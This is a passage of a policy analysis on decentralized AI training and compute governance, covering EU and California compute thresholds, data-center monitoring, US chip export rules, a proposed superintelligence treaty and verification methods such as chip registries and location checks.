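Under the EU AI Act, the "provider" is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The Commission says a consortium's provider will usually be its coordinator, but could be the consortium itself, depending on the case. A group of hospitals training a model with Flower's software would therefore have a provider responsible for it. Supplying the software alone does not seem to make Flower the provider.

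The coordinator's harder duty may be summarizing the training content, because it would have to rely on each hospital's description of data it cannot access.

California's phrase "initiated the training" also fits a coordinator. The revenue test fits less well, because independent hospitals probably don't become affiliates just by training a model together. If they don't, their revenues wouldn't be combined. If a company as small as Flower coordinated a run above 10^26 operations, it would almost certainly have to publish only the transparency report.

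Flower built Endeavor on other developers' models. The Commission treats a company that modifies a model as the provider of the new version only if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. Flower hasn't named the base model, so outsiders can't calculate that threshold.

Finding someone to hold responsible for a model trained on an open network can be easy or nearly impossible. Covenant AI started the Covenant-72B run and named the model, so a regulator would have known whom to contact. After its founder left, other contributors restarted the network from the public code. If a group like that finished and released a model with no company behind it, the Commission could call the group the provider, but it would still have to identify a person or organization to fine.

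The companies that are easy to find usually don't count as the model's provider. A website that hosts the download is not the provider when the developer uploads the model, and a business that builds a product on the model usually isn't either. Such a business can become the provider if the original developers have clearly excluded the EU market, but an anonymous network has little reason to mention Europe.

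### How soon could this matter?

Covenant-72B is about 21 times below the EU threshold and 208 times below California's. With 20-fold growth a year, the waiting times are:

$$\frac{\ln 21}{\ln 20} \approx 1.0 \text{ year}, \qquad \frac{\ln 208}{\ln 20} \approx 1.8 \text{ years}$$

Projected from March 2026, such runs would reach 10^25 FLOP in spring 2027 and 10^26 around the end of that year. This extrapolation is shaky because growth has already fallen behind the assumed rate. At Covenant-72B's average speed, a network of the same size would need about four and a half years to reach 10^25, so in practice a run that large would need many more chips.

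### Ball's case against thresholds

In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 essay published in Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball predicted that thresholds wouldn't last. His first argument is that as compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more developers every year, until it burdens startups. Forecasts support him. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI has also projected that regulators will have to cope with many models or keep raising the threshold.

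Ball's next premise is that developers keep getting more out of the same compute. He notes that 18 months after GPT-4's launch, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original on key benchmarks. The speed of this progress is uncertain. The Institute for Law and AI's article cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or about 2.5-fold growth a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about sixfold a year. Training that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 after two and a half years at the slower rate, or after 15 months at the faster one.

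Ball also points to models such as OpenAI's o1, which do better when they use more compute to answer a question. A training threshold doesn't count that compute. He thinks SB 1047, a bill meant for the next generation of frontier models, probably wouldn't have covered either of the first two o1 models.

Ball's last addition is distributed training. A developer could split a run into pieces small enough to stay below the limit at each facility, which would defeat know-your-customer rules that apply above a set amount of compute. Ball expects the technique to improve because almost everyone in AI wants it to: large companies short of power, startups and universities short of chips, and Chinese developers under export controls. He acknowledged open questions, including whether a run could span data centers with different owners. Covenant-72B has since shown that it can, at a modest scale.

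Distributed training is the weakest part of Ball's case against thresholds themselves. Splitting a training run of 10^26 operations across sites doesn't change the total or the developer's legal duty. It does lower the chance of catching a developer who ignores that duty, though Ball wasn't very worried about the leading companies doing so.

The Institute for Law and AI's article defends compute thresholds as a first filter. Developers can estimate compute before training but can reliably test a model's abilities only afterwards. Large runs are also so expensive that a high threshold doesn't affect small companies and academics. Models that cross the threshold then get closer scrutiny, such as tests for dangerous abilities. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) similarly recommends using thresholds as a first filter, updating them regularly and combining them with other measures.

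Ball partly agrees, calling thresholds a reasonable approximation for the models that the four largest companies would train over the next couple of years. The main dispute is over how to update them. Cheaper compute is a reason to raise the threshold and better algorithms are a reason to lower it, so a regulator has to decide what the threshold is for. A regulator who wants to track only the few most advanced models should raise it and can mostly ignore networks that trail the frontier. One who wants to catch every model above a fixed level of danger would have to keep lowering it, eventually into the range that open networks can reach.

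### Frontier models below the threshold

The best evidence for Ball's point about efficiency comes from a centralized developer. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the 2026 Claude models took under 10^26 FLOP to train, and that some of these advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

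Unless the legal compute count is higher than Anthropic's, those models aren't "frontier models" under SB 53 and don't need its transparency reports. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if any of its models has crossed the threshold. The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP is ten times lower and would cover any of them above it. So California's threshold already misses, for reasons unrelated to distributed training, models at or near the frontier from a company whose identity and location are known.

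Kaplan's disclosure does make small runs look more important. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a user of the LessWrong forum called it bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers only most Claude models, so the strongest could have used more compute. He guessed that reproducing one of those would still take about 10^26 FLOP, even with the latest methods.

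Nesov's reply holds for now, but efficiency gains would weaken it. If training became six times as efficient each year, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take only Covenant-72B's total compute in three years, even if the network added no chips. At 2.5 times a year, reaching that point would take almost six years. Both estimates assume that the gains carry over to slow links and small runs, which nobody has shown.

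Improvements made after training add to the problem. The Institute for Law and AI's article estimates that current techniques give the same benefit as using 5 to 30 times more training compute. The EU count includes fine-tuning, but not the compute used when people run the model.

Epoch AI concludes that decentralized projects limit which models regulation can affect, at least where enforcement depends on models being trained in large data centers. Today that limit is around 5 × 10^23 FLOP, well below either threshold. It will rise if the networks grow, and models below it will become more capable even if the networks don't.

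### Regulating companies instead of models

Lawmakers could drop the compute test and regulate the developer instead. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill, HB 4668, that would cover any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. This rule would deal well with Kaplan's disclosure, since a big developer would stay covered however efficient its training became.

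Michigan's spending limit would work less well than a compute threshold for open networks, because contributors share the cost. At the rental price Cruz gives, about $50 an hour per node, training Covenant-72B would have cost roughly $1.6 million in total. A run of 10^26 FLOP at the same efficiency would cost about $340 million. If a thousand contributors split that equally, each would spend about $340,000, far below Michigan's limit.

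## Do data-center monitoring and chip export controls still work when training is spread out?

Governments can enforce a compute threshold only if they can check what developers report. Data-center monitoring helps because large sites take up land, draw a lot of power and belong to companies with purchase records. Cloud companies also know who rents their chips. Export controls work earlier, by limiting how many advanced chips a country can get. Spreading a training run over many sites makes it harder to detect from the buildings, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips the run needs.

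### What monitoring can still see

Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think fears about spread-out training are overstated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they argue that only about a dozen companies own enough chips for a frontier run, however many buildings the chips sit in, and that a government can track what those companies buy. A secret project would need a lot of money and scarce chips, and each of its data centers would still be too big to hide. The large fiber-optic construction projects needed to connect them would also be easy to spot. Cloud companies record their customers' usage and network traffic, and could share those records with a government.

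The fiber argument has held up least well. It applies to runs that exchange gradients at every step, such as Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, which would use 4,800 km of cable. Big companies do leave a trail when they build such networks. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that Microsoft had signed over $10 billion of contracts to link its data centers. But Photon's slowest link ran at 0.8 Gbps and Covenant-72B's contributors joined over the internet, so neither run needed a dedicated fiber network.

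The argument about site size is holding up better for now. A Covenant node could be a single eight-chip server, far too small to see in satellite images, but the whole run used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. The largest developers still prefer big campuses. Epoch AI points out that many monitoring proposals depend on training over the internet staying far behind the frontier.

The argument about purchases is stronger, because the number of chips a run needs doesn't fall when they sit in different places. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second. If chips average 40% of that for 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, a run at California's threshold needs

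$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 10^{15} \times 8.64 \times 10^{6}} \approx 29{,}000 \text{ H100s}$$

At about $31,000 each, 29,000 chips would cost about $900 million. Photon's 1.9-fold overhead would raise that to 55,000 chips and $1.7 billion. Purchases that large leave records, however many buildings the buyer spreads the chips across.

The claim that only a dozen companies could do it is weaker, but not because of low-communication training. Transformer expected future models to need about ten times more compute, which would have meant that few owners had enough chips. Instead, most of Anthropic's 2026 models took under 10^26 FLOP. 29,000 H100s is only about 0.2% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, so more than a dozen companies and governments probably own that many.

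Reinforcement learning could weaken the case further, as the same article warned. The nodes that generated attempts for INTELLECT-2 still needed chips, but they didn't need large sites or dedicated fiber.

### Divided runs and the missing off switch

Kryś and colleagues take the risks more seriously. They worry that someone could split one run among several cloud providers, each of which would see only part of it. Providers might detect this from their customers' data traffic, but it would be hard unless they shared information. Low-communication training makes it harder because the sites exchange data less often. One safeguard is know-your-customer rules, which require cloud providers to identify customers who rent large amounts of compute. In mid-2025, Kryś and colleagues thought work on these rules was moving too slowly, though they were unsure how likely anyone was to try to split a run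 this way.

They also expect powerful models to reach more people, especially if the companies that now publish their models' weights stop doing so. They recommend judging this by "marginal risk", meaning the danger it adds beyond what people could do anyway. That added danger looks small today because anyone can download open-weight models much stronger than Covenant-72B, and Flower itself built Endeavor on such models.

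Preserving an off switch is a harder problem. People who download an open-weight model still need specialized chips to run it at scale, and those chips usually sit in data centers where a government can intervene. A true peer-to-peer network, in which the nodes coordinate directly, might leave no such place for training or running a model. Photon has a central server, which an authority could order its host to switch off. Covenant's network came closer to having no off switch, since contributors restarted it after its founder left. But each node needed at least eight B200s, and the companies that host such machines could cut off any they identified as part of the network.

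### Why export controls keep most of their force

Photon needed nearly twice as much compute as ordinary training. Decoupled DiLoCo lost almost nothing, but it didn't let Google use fewer chips either. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to stay relevant because low-communication training changes how developers can use compute without reducing how much they need.

Distributed training would make small clusters of chips more useful. According to Andersson Lipcsey and Negele's *Pooling Europe's compute* (2026), Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, against roughly 1.4 million in the United States. Distributed training would not narrow that gap, but it would let Europe pool chips that now sit in clusters too small for frontier training. At 40% of peak speed, all 123,000 together could perform 10^26 operations in 24 days, before any loss from spreading out the work.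 A country under export controls could benefit in the same way by pooling the chips it already has.

Distributed training could also make better use of older chips. Decoupled DiLoCo doesn't make fast groups of chips wait for slow ones, so old and new chips could work on the same training run. Very fast links between sites matter less too. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could focus more on the networking equipment inside each node and on the chips' memory speed, because both would still limit training at each site.

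US rules in late 2026 cover both shipped and rented chips. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. Its conditions limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of the volume sold for use in the United States. The buyer must also screen its remote users.

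The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, targets rented compute. Exporters now need a license to supply overseas data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. In practice, this is a know-your-customer rule, because data centers must investigate who owns or controls their customers. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for qualifying companies with US headquarters, subject to reporting.

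The limit for "significant" compute is 12 million points of processing performance, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). An H100 counts for about 15,800 points, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. For spread-out training, this rule fills a gap in shipping controls, because a remote customer can use chips that never enter its own country. If the customer rents from several data centers, officials will have to compare the data centers' records.

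Congress may go further. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding stricter chip measures to the annual defense bill, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes three bills:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It also covers remote access.
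- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of machines that make advanced chips.

Scott's was the last approval the bills needed to join the package, but as of 5 December Congress had not passed it.

### A treaty that reaches down to 16 chips

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have proposed much stricter rules. They want governments to stop anyone from building AI far smarter than humans until people know how to do it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) outlines a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those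 above 10^22. Owners would have to register any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips, and keep it in a monitored facility.

Governments would combine supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power data, inspections, intelligence work and whistleblowers to find existing chips. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips until tamper-resistant monitoring built into them could take over some of the work.

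The limit is low because a small cluster can't do much alone. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Hardware below proposed registration limits could still exceed existing compute thresholds when combined, though at a higher cost. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines this problem. Scher and colleagues believe their plan would work if governments adopted it today, but they acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist and that better algorithms could undermine the plan, which is why they would also restrict some AI research.

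Flower could probably repeat its 7B run under this treaty without approval, because each site had eight H100s and the whole run used less than 10^22 FLOP. A full 13B run, at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, would need approval. So would Covenant-72B, and even one of its eight-B200 nodes would have to be in a monitored facility, because a B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100. The treaty would rule out Marin's 535-billion-parameter model, at about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A consortium of known institutions could therefore keep doing research, but it couldn't train a model close to today's frontier.

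### Which remedies suit scattered chips?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into checking the uses of compute that developers declare and making sure there are no undeclared ones. The second task includes looking for "large, decentralized collections of AI chips". The most useful measures for finding them add up chips or rentals across sites.

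A chip registry does this directly if it records each chip's owner as well as its address. New chips are easier to register than the millions already in use because they come from a concentrated supply chain. A registry also depends on owners reporting resales. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends that a single body keep track of where each chip should be, even if it changes hands several times.

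Location verification tests whether a chip is really there. In a ping-based system, servers at known places send the chip a signal and time the reply. Signals travel through fiber at about 200,000 km per second, so a reply after *t* seconds puts the chip within a distance of

$$d \le \frac{200{,}000 \times t}{2} \text{ km}$$

A reply after 10 milliseconds would show that the chip is at most 1,000 km away. CSET judges a system that checks location this way feasible at a "non-trivial" cost and thinks it would produce leads about smuggling, but also finds significant shortcomings. The biggest one for spread-out training is that a chip's location doesn't show what the chip is working on, so ten licensed sites could all pass the location check while taking part in an undeclared run.

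There is now less doubt that chipmakers can build chip tracking. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other companies, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that Nvidia will also require specialist cloud firms outside the United States to use the tool.

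Inspections can follow up on suspicious readings, but spreading the same amount of compute over more sites means more visits. The Chip Security Act has another weakness, which Rehman identified in the March version (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). That version made inspections only one of several options and called for them to be "periodic" without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal background, but the criticism is sound.

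Whistleblower programs need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them among the methods closest to ready. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A secret training run spread over many sites might involve more staff, and so more people who could report it, though a small team renting chips remotely might need very few. Rewards would help only if the people who knew also trusted the government to protect them.

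Sharing information between cloud providers is the best way to detect a training run split across chips rented from several of them, because it lets someone add up each customer's rentals. It can't reveal chips that a developer owns. Nvidia now reportedly asks specialist cloud firms for lists of their customers before allocating chips, so a private company may soon know more about customers across providers than any regulator does.

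A Flower-style consortium has named members and a coordinator, so it would find most of these remedies manageable:

| Remedy | Effect on a consortium of hospitals training one model |
|---|---|
| Chip registry | Each hospital lists its own chips, and the coordinator can supply the total |
| Location verification | Easy to pass, because the chips stay at known addresses |
| Inspections | Several sites to visit, with patient records nearby |
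| Whistleblower rewards | Little cost to honest members, and staff at every hospital could report a problem |
| Cloud information sharing | Hospitals that rent chips look like separate customers unless the coordinator declares the joint run |

### What tighter rules would cost

The most direct conflict is over private data. Kryś and colleagues think that federated training and similar methods could give developers access to much more data than they can use now. Because the data wouldn't have to cross borders, countries could also cooperate without giving up control of it.

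One verification method that Baker and colleagues describe is to repeat parts of a training run to check that the developer described it accurately. For a model trained across hospitals, this could require access to the records that federated training is meant to keep private. Running the check on secure machines at each hospital might solve this problem, but the hospitals would have to install and pay for the machines.

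AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) is a plan aimed at national control. Countries and institutions would train a shared open model while keeping their raw data at their own nodes, then adapt the model to their own laws and values. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, is the project's chief science adviser, and its founders scheduled a first workshop for May 2026. Participants would still need chips, and under the November rule a Brazilian university would need a US license to import advanced ones for its node.

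Control over chips also concentrates power. Kryś and colleagues see cheap, collectively owned models as one possible protection against domination by a few companies or governments, though they take no position on whether decentralization is good overall. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could centralize information and power. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty carries some authoritarian risk.

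The burden of the rules depends heavily on the smallest projects they cover. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which would exempt most hospital consortia. The treaty's limit of 16 H100s would affect many ordinary university clusters.
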